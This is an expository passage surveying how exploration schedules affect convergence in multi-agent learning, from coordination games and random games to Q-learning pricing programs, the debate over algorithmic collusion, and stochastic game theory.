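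In the simplest game, each player has two actions, and both get 10 if they match and 0 if they don't. The independent learners coordinated within a few dozen rounds and reached each of the two equilibria in about half of the 100 runs. Seeing the partner's actions helped only slightly, because the softmax rule used values averaged over the partner's play, and independent learners estimate roughly the same averages.

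This schedule ends exploration early. By round 30 the temperature is 0.68, and a player with estimates of 10 and 0 would choose the worse action about four times in ten million rounds. The logarithmic cooling that is safe for a single learner is far slower. Ending exploration early does no harm in the simplest game, because the players have already coordinated, but in the next game, what players learn while still choosing almost at random hurts them.

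| | Partner: first | Partner: second | Partner: third |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 0 | k |
| Second | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Third | k | 0 | 10 |

The penalty k is zero or negative. The game has three pure equilibria, two with a payoff of 10 and one with a payoff of 2. Against a partner who chooses at random, the average payoff is (10 + k)/3 for the first and third actions and 2/3 for the second, so the second has the highest average if k is below −8. At k = −100, the first and third actions average −30, and the players almost always ended at the equilibrium with a payoff of 2. The closer k was to zero, the more often they reached one of the better equilibria.

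In the "climbing game", the players first settle on something that isn't an equilibrium.

| | Partner: first | Partner: second | Partner: third |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| Second | −30 | 7 | 0 |
| Third | 0 | 6 | 5 |

Against a random partner, the third action is the best choice for both players, so they begin by earning 5 each. The column player then finds that it can earn 6 with the second action, and after it switches, the row player finds that it can earn 7 by doing the same. They stay at this equilibrium. To reach the one with a payoff of 11, they would have to switch together, since a player who switches alone loses 30.

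Claus and Boutilier conclude that both kinds of learner converge almost surely to a pure equilibrium in common-payoff games if their exploration is GLIE. They argue informally that a player who could do better will eventually find out, provided that the partner isn't exploring at the same time, and that fading exploration makes such coincidences rare. Fading exploration also makes each improvement slower than the last. Chapman and colleagues object that Claus and Boutilier never work out how often the players have to sample to converge. The schedule of 16 × 0.9ᵗ also does not satisfy the requirement of infinitely many trials.

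Joint-action learners can do better if they deliberately explore where payoffs are high. Claus and Boutilier tested three rules for doing this at k = −10, where a random partner makes the three actions nearly equal (average payoffs of 0, 0.67 and 0) and ordinary softmax learners ended sometimes at a payoff of 10 and sometimes at 2. One rule multiplied each action's best possible payoff by the probability that the partner would play the matching action, and another averaged its best possible and expected payoffs. Learners using either rule reached an equilibrium with a payoff of 10 every time. The third rule used only the best possible payoff and did badly because the players could not coordinate on one of the two good equilibria.

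### Breaking the conditions on purpose

Chapman and colleagues' theorems require exploration to fade very slowly, and their experiments tested players that don't meet this requirement. In their game, three players choose between two actions. All get 5 if they all choose the first and 2 if they all choose the second. Otherwise the odd one out gets 1 and the others get nothing. Random noise obscures these payoffs, and its maximum size in either direction ranges from 5 to 10 across scenarios. The abstract mentions randomly generated games, but only the noise differed between runs. The results come from 2,500 runs of 800 rounds, plus some longer runs.

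| Learner | Exploration | Share at an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive play, memory of 8 rounds | ε = t^(−1/24)/8 | 83% |
| Better replies, memory of 3 rounds | ε = t^(−1/9)/8 | 86% |
| Better replies, memory of 3 rounds | Softmax, τ = 16 × 0.9ᵗ | About 96% |
| Joint-action learners | Softmax, τ = 16 × 0.9ᵗ | About 92% |
| Independent learners | ε = t^(−1/3)/8 | About 97% after 10,000 rounds |
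| Independent learners | Softmax, τ = 16 × 0.9ᵗ | Under 60% |

(For the last row, the paper's text names the joint-action learners, but that contradicts the 92% it gives for them, and the surrounding discussion is about independent learners.)

Only the first two rows meet all the conditions of the theorems, yet they show less equilibrium play than the third because of exploration. In round 800, an adaptive player still chooses at random 9.5% of the time, and with three such players at least one leaves the equilibrium in about 13% of rounds. Without the random choices, more than 96% of the play in both rows would have been at an equilibrium.

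Under the fast schedules, players stop learning while some of their estimates are still wrong, and runs that are out of equilibrium by then stay out of it. Extending the runs to 2,500 rounds did not noticeably improve the results. Play keeps improving under the slow schedules, but exploration would disturb at least 4% of rounds until about round one million for the better-reply players and round 10¹⁶ for the adaptive players. A designer who needs good play within a few thousand rounds might reasonably prefer a fast schedule, even though it violates the theorem's conditions, at least in a game this small.

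The rule also affected which equilibrium the players reached. More than 80% of the time, the learners that met the conditions were at the equilibrium with a payoff of 5. Joint-action learners with ε = t^(−1/3)/8 reached it in 76% of runs.

### How often random games have cycles

All these games reward coordination, which makes convergence easy. To test learning in games more generally, researchers draw the payoffs at random, keep them fixed, and let simulated players learn.

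Pangallo, Heinrich and Farmer (2017), in *Best reply structure and equilibrium convergence in generic games*, start with the simplest process, in which two players take turns best-responding to each other's last action. Play ends at a pure Nash equilibrium or in a cycle. With two actions each, two of the 16 possible assignments of best replies form the cycle of matching pennies, so one random game in eight has it. Cycles become more common as the number of actions grows. If each player has 30 actions and the players' payoffs are independent, 84% of games have at least one cycle and 36% have no pure equilibrium. Cycles are also more common when the players' interests are opposed. With ten actions each and a correlation of −0.7 between the players' payoffs, only 2.7% of games have no cycles.

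Theorists have proved convergence for potential games and coordination games, which have no best-reply cycles and so are a small part of the space of large games. But real games aren't drawn at random, and Pangallo and colleagues leave open whether the games people design are also unusual in lacking cycles.

They then simulated six learning rules in 1,000 random games with 20 actions per player, with 100 starting points for each game. Three of the rules never discount the past:

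- fictitious play;
- the replicator equation;
- the Bush–Mosteller rule, under which a player repeats actions more often when they pay more than it has come to expect.

The other three are versions of experience-weighted attraction (EWA), a softmax rule that economists developed to describe how people play in experiments. In these simulations, past payoffs lost 18% of their weight each round, so their weight halved every three and a half rounds. One version learned from the opponent's exact mixed strategy, another learned from sampled actions, and in the third, each player tried to anticipate the opponent's next adjustment.

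Each game's predicted failure score was the number of actions per player that lie on cycles, divided by that number plus the number of pure equilibria. For example, a game with one pure equilibrium and one four-step cycle, which uses two actions of each player, scores 2/3. The score explained more than 75% of the variation in how often each of the six rules failed to settle, but it is less reliable for a single game. Fictitious play failed less often than predicted because it can also approach mixed equilibria, and some runs failed in games without any cycle.

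Convergence also depends on the order of moves. Heinrich, Jang and colleagues (2021), in *Best-response dynamics, playing sequences, and convergence to equilibrium in random games*, prove that when players best-respond in a fixed rotation, the share of games in which they reach a pure equilibrium shrinks to zero as games get larger. If a randomly chosen player moves each time, play reaches a pure equilibrium in almost all large games that have one. The random order helps only with more than two players. With two, it cannot break a cycle, because a player who moves twice in a row has no reason to change the second time. Wiese and Heinrich (2021), in *The Frequency of Convergent Games under Best-Response Dynamics*, find that when players move in succession, the share of games in which play converges goes to zero as the number of players or actions grows.

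### Temperature and memory in random games

Best replies correspond to a temperature of zero. Galla and Farmer (2011), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, studied what happens at positive temperatures in games with 50 actions per player. Their players use a form of EWA in which the score of every action changes by

$$Q(a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(a) + u(a)$$

and a softmax with intensity β turns the scores into probabilities. Here u(a) is the expected payoff against the opponent's current strategy, so the process has no randomness. The scores are the estimates of Q-learning divided by α, which means that the ratio α/β is the temperature τ of the earlier sections. Galla and Farmer held β at 0.01 and varied the memory loss α. A player with a long memory is therefore also a cold player.

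Play settled when α was large and the game was close to zero-sum. When α was small and the payoffs were uncorrelated, play typically cycled or became chaotic. In chaotic play, two runs with almost identical starting strategies soon have nothing in common. In the most irregular cases, an action could have a probability as low as 10⁻⁷² for a long time and then suddenly become one of the most common. Galla and Farmer conjecture that some games are unlearnable by any method that relies on past play, because an opponent this irregular is as unpredictable as noise. *Towards a taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 x 2 games* (2017) finds chaos even with two actions per player instead of 50. The proof that two softmax players with two actions each always settle doesn't rule this out, because it holds only in the limit of small steps.

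Sanders, Farmer and Galla (2018), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, extended the same rule to any number of players p. For games with very many actions and uncorrelated payoffs, they calculated that play settles at a unique point only if

$$\frac{\alpha}{\beta} > \sqrt{(p-1)\,e}$$

where e is about 2.718. The unit here is the spread in average payoff among a player's actions when everyone else mixes evenly. The threshold is 1.65 for two players and 4.9 for ten. At the threshold, two players choose an action that is one standard deviation better than average 1.8 times as often as an average one. Ten players can choose it only 1.2 times as often, so they hardly respond to payoffs at all. (Measured against single entries of the payoff table, the threshold falls as players are added, because averaging over more opponents makes a player's actions more alike.)

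Below the threshold, play is mostly chaotic if the players' payoffs are negatively correlated. If the payoffs are positively correlated, the players settle at one of several points, depending on where they started. In this calculation, play in two-player zero-sum games settles at any positive temperature, but with three or more players it is chaotic over a range of low temperatures. The theorem that zero-sum networks always settle does not apply to these games, because a player's payoff depends on the whole combination of actions and not on separate two-player games.

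To check the calculation, Sanders and colleagues ran 500 starting points for each setting, with up to 500,000 steps per run. They counted a run as settled if no probability varied by more than 1% over 10,000 steps. A payoff table for ten players with ten actions each has 100 billion entries, so they could simulate only small games, from two players with 50 actions to five players with four. The calculation matched the simulations well for two players but consistently overestimated the threshold for five. Some runs looked chaotic for a long time and then suddenly settled, so a run that fails to converge may just be slow.

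None of these simulations lowers the temperature during play. They are relevant to decaying exploration because players who slowly lower their temperature pass through the same range, from high temperatures where play settles to low ones where it usually doesn't. The theory of the ring of three predicts this loss of convergence for one particular game, and in the simulations it occurs in most large games with opposed interests.

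### Lowering one player's temperature at a time

If play becomes unstable below some temperature, one can try to stop just above it. *On the Stability of Learning in Network Games with Many Players* describes a procedure for doing so, in these steps:

1. All players start at temperatures high enough to guarantee that play converges to a QRE.
2. When play has settled, a coordinator calculates how much each player could gain by deviating, using the exact formula τ(H + ln p_max).
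3. The coordinator lowers the temperature of the player with the largest gain by a small amount, and everyone learns again.
4. If play no longer settles, the procedure stops and keeps the last QRE. In the experiments, play counted as settled if every probability stayed within one part in 100,000 over the last 500 rounds.

Only the player with the largest gain matters in step 3, because that gain is the δ of the whole profile.

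The paper tests the procedure on 500 random ring games with 15 players, two actions per player and payoffs between 0 and 5. The profiles came closer to Nash equilibrium, but it shows the improvements only as histograms, without an average.

In one of the smaller test games, five players sit in a ring. A player gets 1 for choosing its first action when its predecessor chooses the second, 2 for the reverse, and 0 if they match. In the Nash equilibrium, each chooses the first action a third of the time and earns 0.67. Solving for the QRE with equal temperatures shows that a player can gain at most 0.20 by deviating at τ = 4, where convergence is guaranteed, and at most 0.09 at about τ = 0.59, where the QRE becomes unstable. The procedure can thus halve the distance to equilibrium in this game, but a player could still raise its payoff by more than a tenth.

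The players cannot do this on their own, because someone must know all their strategies and set their temperatures. They also learn from exact expected payoffs, without the noise of sampled actions.

### Human players

In a simulation, the researcher chooses the learning rule and the exploration schedule, and the result holds for that combination. In a laboratory experiment, the researcher sees only the players' choices and has to fit a model to infer how much they explore.

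McKelvey and Palfrey fitted the logit QRE to data from several earlier experiments and estimated the precision λ = 1/τ. They expected λ to increase as subjects learned to judge the payoffs better. It generally did increase with experience, which means the estimated temperature τ fell.

A rising λ is weaker evidence of convergence than it seems, because the fit assumes that players are at a quantal response equilibrium (QRE) throughout each block of rounds. In ordinary matching pennies, the QRE is 50–50 for every λ, so λ cannot be estimated, and players who cycle through the four outcomes have the same average frequencies as players who mix. The estimate also combines deliberate exploration with misjudged payoffs and carelessness, and a decaying schedule controls only the exploration.

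Galla and Farmer compared their settings with EWA parameters that other researchers had fitted to experimental data. The fitted values suggest that people may play near or inside the chaotic region, but the values varied widely from game to game, and most of the games were small. The weight people gave to the payoffs of actions they didn't choose ranged from 0 to 0.94, whereas in the simulations it was 1.

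*Learning in games with unstable equilibria* (Benaïm, Hofbauer and Hopkins, 2009) contains a testable prediction about cycles when players give more weight to recent rounds. In Shapley's game, players who weight all rounds equally go around the cycle in ever longer runs, so their average play never settles. If the weight on past rounds instead shrinks by a constant share α each round, every run lasts about 0.38/α rounds, or about four rounds at α = 0.1. Because the runs stop growing, average play converges even though play itself keeps cycling. Benaïm, Hofbauer and Hopkins call this average the TASP, for "time average of the Shapley polygon".

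In Shapley's game, the TASP and the Nash equilibrium both put a third on each action, so average play cannot show which theory is right. Cason, Friedman and Hopkins (2010), in *Testing the TASP*, therefore used two versions of rock-paper-scissors with a fourth action called Dumb. Both versions have the same Nash equilibrium, but it is stable under learning in only one. The TASP predicts that players will choose Dumb much less often in the unstable version. With high payoffs, subjects in the unstable version chose Dumb less often and played further from the Nash equilibrium, as predicted. But in every treatment, they chose Dumb more often than the theory predicts.

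Frey and Goldstone (2013) found in *Cyclic Game Dynamics Driven by Iterated Reasoning* that groups of people playing the Mod Game fell into stable and efficient cycles that no fixed-point solution can explain. The Mod Game is a game for many players that resembles rock-paper-scissors and rewards each player for thinking exactly one step ahead of the others. Some economists had argued that people who reason about each other's reasoning would settle at an equilibrium sooner. The subjects reasoned about two steps ahead and added roughly half a step with each session, but they kept cycling.

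## Pricing algorithms whose exploration decays

Many economists have simulated markets in which Q-learners set prices and explore less over time. These programs usually end up charging more than the competitive price. Some economists think the programs have learned to keep each other's prices high, while others think the programs stopped exploring before learning that undercutting is profitable.

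### When a high price is an equilibrium

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) sets up the market model that many later studies copy or vary. Two firms sell similar products that each cost 1 to make. Buyers tend to choose the cheaper product, but some choose the other and some buy neither.

In a single round, the Nash equilibrium is for both firms to charge about 1.47, which gives each a profit of 0.223. If both charged 1.93, the price that maximizes their joint profit, each would earn 0.338. That is not an equilibrium of a single round, because either firm could earn 0.412 by alone cutting its price to 1.66.

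When firms meet every round and remember past prices, a strategy is a rule that sets the next price according to earlier prices. A Nash equilibrium of the repeated game is a pair of rules that neither firm would gain by replacing. Suppose each firm charges 1.93 until someone undercuts and 1.47 forever after, a rule known as a grim trigger. A firm that undercuts gains 0.074 once and then loses 0.115 in every later round. With a discount factor of 0.95, meaning that a payoff in the next round is worth 0.95 of the same payoff now, the later losses add up to 2.2, so undercutting is unprofitable. It is an equilibrium for both firms to use the grim trigger at any discount factor above about 0.4. It is also an equilibrium for both to charge 1.47 in every round, whatever the earlier prices were.

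Learners can miss the Nash equilibrium of the one-shot game and still reach a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. A price of 1.8 is enough to tell whether they missed the one-shot equilibrium, but whether they reached a repeated-game equilibrium depends on what each program would do if the other cut its price.

### The standard experiment

Calvano and colleagues let each program choose among 15 prices and remember both firms' prices from the previous round. The remembered pair is the state s, so there are 225 states and 3,375 combinations of state and price. For each combination the program keeps an estimate, which it updates by the full Q-learning rule:

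$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\Big[r + \gamma \max_{b} Q(s',b)\Big]$$

Here r is the profit in this round, s′ is the next state and γ is the discount factor, set to 0.95. The programs are epsilon-greedy, with an exploration rate in round t of

$$\varepsilon_t = e^{-\beta t}$$

The pricing programs start by choosing entirely at random. The experiment covered a grid of 10,000 combinations of α and β, with 1,000 runs for each. A run counted as converged once neither program's preferred price had changed in any state for 100,000 rounds. Nearly all runs converged, after 850,000 rounds on average in the middle of the grid. If the firms changed their prices every five minutes, that would take about eight years.

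Calvano and colleagues measure the outcome by profit gain, which is 0% at the one-shot equilibrium and 100% at the joint maximum. The gain averaged between 70% and 90% across the grid. The table shows results for their main setting, with α = 0.15 and β = 0.000004.

| Prices at the end of the run | Share of runs | Average profit gain | Runs in which both programs best-respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 64% | 86% | 67% |
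| Cycle of two rounds | 24% | 85% | 29% |
| Longer cycle | 12% | 79% | 2.5% |
| All runs | 100% | 85% | 50.5% |

The profit gain fell to 64% with three firms and to 56% with four. Prices were almost always above the one-shot equilibrium but rarely high enough to maximize joint profit.

### A schedule that runs out

The exploration rates e^(−βt) add up to about 1/β, or 250,000 expected random choices in the main setting. On average, a program makes only 84 more random choices after round two million, and between one and two after round three million. Because the total is finite, the schedule is not GLIE, and the theorem that guarantees that a lone Q-learner converges to the optimal policy would not apply even if the rival never changed its rule.

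Memory makes the shortage worse. For an estimate to be updated purely by chance, both programs must have explored in the previous round to produce the right state, and the program must explore again in the current one. The probability of all three choices is e^(−3βt), so they occur together in about 83,000 rounds over the whole run, spread over 3,375 estimates. Calvano and colleagues estimate that this gives about 20 random updates per estimate.

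A schedule under which exploration never ran out would do worse within any feasible time. A chance visit to a given combination requires three random choices to coincide, as when three players explore a joint action, so visits to every combination continue forever only if ε falls no faster than t^(−1/3). After a million rounds on that schedule, a given estimate would have received about 0.004 such visits. The exponential schedule doesn't guarantee that visits continue forever, but it explores far more early on.

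In the middle of the grid, a program that has reached round 850,000 has about 20 random choices left, so its preferences stop changing partly because it rarely tries anything new. Memoryless players in the prisoner's dilemma stopped changing outside equilibrium for the same reason. A stable price is therefore no evidence of equilibrium, which has to be checked in each run.

Calvano and colleagues tested whether their pricing programs had reached equilibrium by holding the rival's final rule fixed and calculating the best response to it. In half of the runs, both programs were best-responding in the states that occurred, which makes the outcome a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. Over all runs, the average loss compared with a best response was 0.2%. More exploration made equilibrium play more common. But the programs very rarely best-responded in all 225 states, as subgame perfection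 (a stricter notion of equilibrium) requires.

### Punishment or unfinished learning

To find out what keeps prices high, Calvano and colleagues forced one program to cut its price for a single round after the run had converged. The rival responded by lowering its price, and both then returned to the old price, usually within five to seven rounds. When the price had been 1.78, the rival cut it by about 13%, to roughly 1.54, and the forced cut reduced the first program's discounted profit by 3–4% on average. More than 95% of all the cuts they tried were unprofitable. The grim trigger never appeared because it could not survive exploration, since one random price cut would leave both programs in a price war.

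The control experiments support the same reading. Programs without memory, which cannot punish, earned only slightly more than the competitive profit. When the discount factor was 0.35, so that future punishment hardly mattered, the profit gain fell to 16%, and the coarse price grid alone could account for nearly 12%. The profit gain also tended to be largest where exploration was extensive and learning slow, although too much exploration or overly slow learning reduced it. If high prices simply resulted from too little exploration, one would expect more exploration to lower the profit gain.

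In *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Abada and Lambin dispute this reading. They simulated programs that trade electricity using batteries and see only past market prices and their own payoffs. The programs quickly reached decisions that looked collusive, which Abada and Lambin attribute to imperfect exploration rather than sophisticated strategies. In *Less than meets the eye* (2024), Lambin goes further, arguing that the high prices and apparent punishments are not causally linked and that both come from simultaneous experiments and learning inertia. If two programs happen to try high prices in the same round, each records a high payoff for its own price, and slow updating preserves that estimate.

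Several tests count against the punishment story. Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating*, summarize some of them:

- Epivent and Lambin found that the programs also respond with lower prices when a rival *raises* its price, and that they do so even where they have learned prices below the competitive level.
- Eschenbaum and colleagues found that programs don't collude when they operate outside the environment in which they trained.
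- Abada, Lambin and Tchakarov found that more advanced algorithms earn more than Q-learners without colluding.

Calvano and colleagues ran a version of the second test. When they paired each trained program with a new partner and switched off exploration, the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%. It recovered to somewhat below its old level in less than a tenth of the original learning time, so what the programs had learned was mostly specific to their partner but still of some use with others. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) reviews work in which Q-learners with a high enough exploration rate did not collude at all.

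The two sides are partly answering different questions. In the half of the runs where both programs best-respond, neither could earn more by cutting its price, so unfinished learning cannot be what keeps the price up. In the other half, the average loss from not best-responding is only about 0.4%. But the equilibrium check takes the rival's pricing rule as given and does not show how the rule arose. If a program lowers its price after any disturbance, a price cut by its rival is unprofitable even though the program never learned to punish cuts in particular. Epivent and Lambin's test suggests that something like this is happening.

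Calvano's group has since accepted that some of the high prices are not real collusion. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Collusion*, call collusion spurious when it arises in markets where collusion is impossible or could not be an equilibrium, and genuine when a scheme of reward and punishment supports it. They examine how the rate and mode of exploration affect which one occurs. An earlier paper, *Algorithmic collusion, genuine and spurious*, responds to results by Asker, Fershtman and Pakes by arguing that Asker, Fershtman and Pakes's programs explored mechanically, and that programs which explore at random learn genuinely collusive strategies.

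Chica, Guo and Lerman (2025), in *Learning to Charge More*, prove that spurious collusion can lock in. In their model, the programs explore by softmax for a limited number of rounds, then always choose the price with the highest estimate. Suppose all estimates start at zero and the programs happen to choose the same high price in every exploration round. That price earns a profit, so its estimate rises while the others stay at zero. When exploration ends, the programs keep charging it because they never learned that undercutting is more profitable. Each extra round of exploration makes this sequence less likely, so the proof gives a lower bound on the probability of lock-in, not its usual frequency.

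The same argument works for the competitive price, so which price the programs settle on can depend on chance during the exploration phase. Chica and colleagues also show that if each program charges the high price no matter what the other does, the outcome is an equilibrium only if that price is already an equilibrium of the one-shot game. If the estimates happen to produce a grim trigger, the outcome is an equilibrium for patient enough firms.

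### Who would choose a decaying schedule?

In these experiments the researcher gives both programs the same schedule, but in a market each firm would choose its own. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (Carissimo, Falniowski and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats the choice of settings as a game between the designers. Each designer picks a step size, an exploration rate and a discount factor, with ten possible values for each, which makes 1,000 possible settings. The programs then play 40,000 rounds of price competition with seven prices, and the designer's payoff is the average profit over all rounds. Profits lost to exploration therefore lower the payoff, whereas Calvano and colleagues measured profits only after learning had ended.

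Carissimo and colleagues simulated each of the one million pairs of settings 40 times. In the only symmetric equilibrium between the designers, both choose an exploration rate of 0.278, a step size of 0.12 and a discount factor of 0.22. Programs with these settings produce noisy prices only slightly above the competitive level. Carissimo and colleagues therefore conclude that decaying exploration is not a best response, and that the steady high prices in earlier studies would require the designers to coordinate their settings.

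The second conclusion is plausible, but the simulations don't test the first. Every exploration rate in the grid is constant, between 0 and 0.5, so the simulations never compare a decaying schedule with the equilibrium settings. A designer who explored heavily for the first few thousand rounds and then stopped might earn more than one who sets over a quarter of all prices at random forever. The simulations show that the two extremes of the grid, no exploration and an exploration rate of 0.5, are not best responses to each other.

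Conjeaud (2023) starts from a similar setup in *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* but reaches a more pessimistic result. Two designers each choose only the exploration level of their Q-learner and receive its long-run average payoff. For a class of games that includes the prisoner's dilemma, auctions and price competition, he shows that both designers earn more in every equilibrium between them than in the one-shot Nash equilibrium. His simulations suggest that designers choose more exploration than would be best for them jointly. Both papers find payoffs above the competitive level but differ over how far above. Part of the difference may arise because Carissimo and colleagues count payoffs from the early rounds and Conjeaud does not.

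### Programs that never stop exploring

Demand and costs change, so a firm might want its program to keep exploring. Meylahn and Schäfer (2026), in *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, study this case in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Their Q-learners remember the last round and have constant step sizes and exploration rates. These learners never settle, so Meylahn and Schäfer measure the share of time the learners spend cooperating.

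With one round of memory, a player has 16 possible rules. Only three of them can form a Nash equilibrium when both players use the same one:

- always defect;
- grim trigger, which cooperates only after mutual cooperation;
- win-stay, lose-shift, which cooperates if both players did the same thing in the last round and defects if they did not.

Win-stay, lose-shift supports cooperation when players explore, because after a random defection both players defect once and then return to cooperating. Under the grim trigger, a single random defection ends cooperation until both players happen to explore at once. *Algorithmic and Human Collusion*, a 2025 paper on a simplified market, finds that the most successful pricing programs learn win-stay, lose-shift.

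Which rule prevails depends on how easily random events can reverse a player's preference. Take the prisoner's dilemma from earlier, with 4 for a lone defector, 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for a lone cooperator. Suppose the exploration rate is very small. If both always defect, a player who cooperates once loses 1. Under win-stay, lose-shift, a player who defects once gains 1 now and loses 2 in the next round, a net loss of

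$$2\gamma - 1$$

The net loss from defecting is positive for any discount factor γ above ½, so cooperation is an equilibrium for such players. But the loss is always less than 1, so preferences under mutual defection are harder to overturn than those under mutual cooperation, and Meylahn and Schäfer's criterion predicts that defection will dominate. If mutual cooperation pays 3.5 instead of 3, the net loss becomes 2.5γ − 0.5, which exceeds 1 when γ is above 0.6. With an exploration rate of 0.1, the full formula raises this threshold to 0.77.

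The test of the criterion covered 13,680 combinations of payoffs and settings, with ten starting points each and 200 million rounds per run. The criterion scored about 0.95 at predicting whether the players would spend most of their time in mutual defection, on a scale where 1 is perfect and a fixed guess gets at most 0.5. It scored only 0.6 to 0.7 at predicting whether mutual cooperation would fill more than half of the time, because exploring players also go through many rounds in which only one cooperates.

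Cooperation can therefore last without any decay in exploration, which weakens the claim that it arises only because exploration ends too soon. But the tests cover only exploration rates between 0.1 and 0.2. At lower rates, runs from different starting points often still gave different results after 200 million rounds. A decaying schedule passes through these low rates, where play can depend on its starting point for longer than experiments last.

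### Prices that change at different times

In most of these simulations, both firms change their prices at the same moment. Conjeaud and colleagues instead let each program update at random times and vary the probability q that the other updates at the same moment.

High prices disappear as q falls to zero if the programs have no memory and explore at a constant rate. As in the prisoner's dilemma cycle, the programs have to return to the high price together. When only one updates, it raises its price alone and loses customers. Conjeaud and colleagues let two programs update together for 100,000 rounds and then separately, and cooperation collapsed after the switch.

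Programs with memory, which explored at rate e^(−βt), were more robust if they could see the rival's current price. Their profits remained high even at q = 0, and they responded to price cuts with a price war, then returned to the old price. If they saw only the rival's average price since their own last update, profits at q = 0 were barely higher than with random prices. Each setting had only ten runs, but the difference is large and suggests that the information a program has about its rival matters at least as much as its exploration schedule.

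### Which equilibrium learning selects

The repeated game has many equilibria, from the competitive price to nearly the joint maximum. Wang and Wu (2026), in *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion*, show that the exploration rule can determine which one learners spend their time at. Their players are not Q-learners. Each holds a belief about the others' strategies, plays a softmax response to it for a long stretch of rounds, and then tests the belief against what it observed. A player whose belief fails the test draws a new one at random. Even if the belief passes, the player sometimes draws a new one, with probability

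$$\xi^{\,f(V)}$$

where V is the payoff the player expects, f is an increasing function and ξ is a number between 0 and 1. With ξ = 0.01, a player with f(V) = 1 explores 1% of the time, and one with f(V) = 2 only 0.01% of the time.

The less a player earns, the more likely it is to disrupt the current arrangement, so arrangements in which even the worst-off player does well are the hardest to disrupt. As ξ goes to zero, the players spend nearly all their time at approximate Nash equilibria that maximize the lowest f(V) among the players. If f is the same for everyone, these equilibria are the best ones for the worst-off player.

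Wang and Wu apply this to Cournot competition, in which firms choose quantities instead of prices. If the firms are patient enough, remember enough rounds and observe the market accurately enough, every outcome that survives in the limit pays each firm more than the one-shot equilibrium. If the firms are identical, their payoffs can come arbitrarily close to the joint maximum. Collusion here results from convergence to equilibrium, not from a failure to learn. However, the result depends on exploration that responds to payoffs, and an epsilon-greedy program on a fixed schedule explores at the same rate regardless of what it earns. The limit also compares different constant values of ξ and does not describe a rate that falls while the firms learn.

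### German petrol stations

Germany's petrol market provides some evidence from real firms. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic pricing and competition*, found that stations' profit margins rose after they adopted pricing software. The researchers could not observe which stations used it, so they inferred adoption from abrupt changes in how a station set its prices. Where two stations competed, margins rose only if both appeared to have adopted it.

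Data of this kind cannot show which exploration rule the programs use. Margins would rise if the programs punished price cuts, if they stopped exploring before trying a lower price, or if they explored forever and cooperated most of the time. The software may not use Q-learning at all, since *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* finds little evidence that the method is widespread in pricing. Carissimo and colleagues propose to tell settings apart by the noise in prices, because a program that has stopped exploring should set very regular prices. But petrol prices also vary with the cost of oil and the demand at each station, so an outsider cannot easily tell a random trial from a response to the market.

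Investigators would need access to the pricing programs to see the rule, and firms rarely disclose their programs. Calvano and colleagues suggest that competition authorities could subpoena the programs and run them in a simulated copy of the market, where investigators could force a price cut and watch the response.

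## Theorems for games with changing states

A pricing program that remembers the last round's prices learns a separate response to each pair of prices, and the price it sets now helps determine which pair it faces next. This setting is a Markov game, or stochastic game. The game has a finite set of states, and in each round the current state and the players' actions determine the payoffs and the probability of moving to each state. A strategy assigns a mix of actions to every state, and players discount future payoffs by a factor γ per round.

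A matrix game is a Markov game with a single state, so a learner that cycles in Shapley's game or in the three-player ring fails to converge in some Markov games. Theorists have therefore concentrated on Markov versions of the matrix games in which learners converge, mainly two-player zero-sum games and games with a common payoff.

### How each state's game depends on the others

The value of an action in a Markov game includes what happens afterwards. If the players choose a and b in state s, one player's value for that pair is

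$$Q(s,a,b) = r(s,a,b) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'\,|\,s,a,b)\,v(s')$$

where r is the immediate payoff, P gives the chance of moving to each state s′, and v(s′) is what the player expects to earn from there on. For fixed v, the values Q form an ordinary payoff table for each state, which theorists call the stage game.

*Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies a two-state version of matching pennies. In state A, player 1 earns 1 if the coins match and player 2 earns 1 if they differ. In state B the roles are reversed. The game moves to the other state whenever player 1 shows heads. At equilibrium, both players play heads with probability 1/2 in both states, and the two states have the same value.

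Suppose γ is 0.95 and player 1 currently estimates that A is worth 0.2 more to it than B. Showing heads in A moves the game to B, which lowers player 1's discounted future payoff by 0.19. Player 1 is then indifferent between the coins only if player 2 shows heads 59.5% of the time, so the stage game in A has a different equilibrium from the true one. As the players move toward that equilibrium, their payoffs in A change, and so does the estimate. Each player's target therefore moves both because the opponent is learning and because the estimated values of the states are changing.

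In 1953 Shapley showed how to solve zero-sum Markov games when the payoffs and transitions are known. His method starts with any guess for the state values, uses it to compute the equilibrium payoff of every stage game, and takes these payoffs as the next guess. Each pass multiplies the largest error by at most the discount factor γ, so 45 passes reduce it to a tenth or less when γ = 0.95.

Early learning algorithms copied this procedure. In Michael Littman's minimax Q-learning (1994), a player estimates a value for every pair of actions and solves the stage game in each round, so the player has to see the opponent's actions and know that the game is zero-sum. Nash-Q learning, which Junling Hu and Michael Wellman published in 2003, extends the idea to other games, where a stage game can have several equilibria with different payoffs. Their convergence proof therefore requires either that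 every stage game that arises during learning has an equilibrium that gives all players their highest possible payoff, or that every one has an equilibrium at which each player would gain if the others deviated. The players must also use that equilibrium in their updates. Few games meet this condition, and nobody can check it in advance because it concerns the estimates made during learning.

Arslan and Yüksel (2015), in *Decentralized Q-Learning for Stochastic Teams and Games*, object that such algorithms require players to share their actions and objectives, and use tables that soon become too large. For example, five players with ten actions each have 100,000 joint actions in every state.

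### Fast strategies and slow state values

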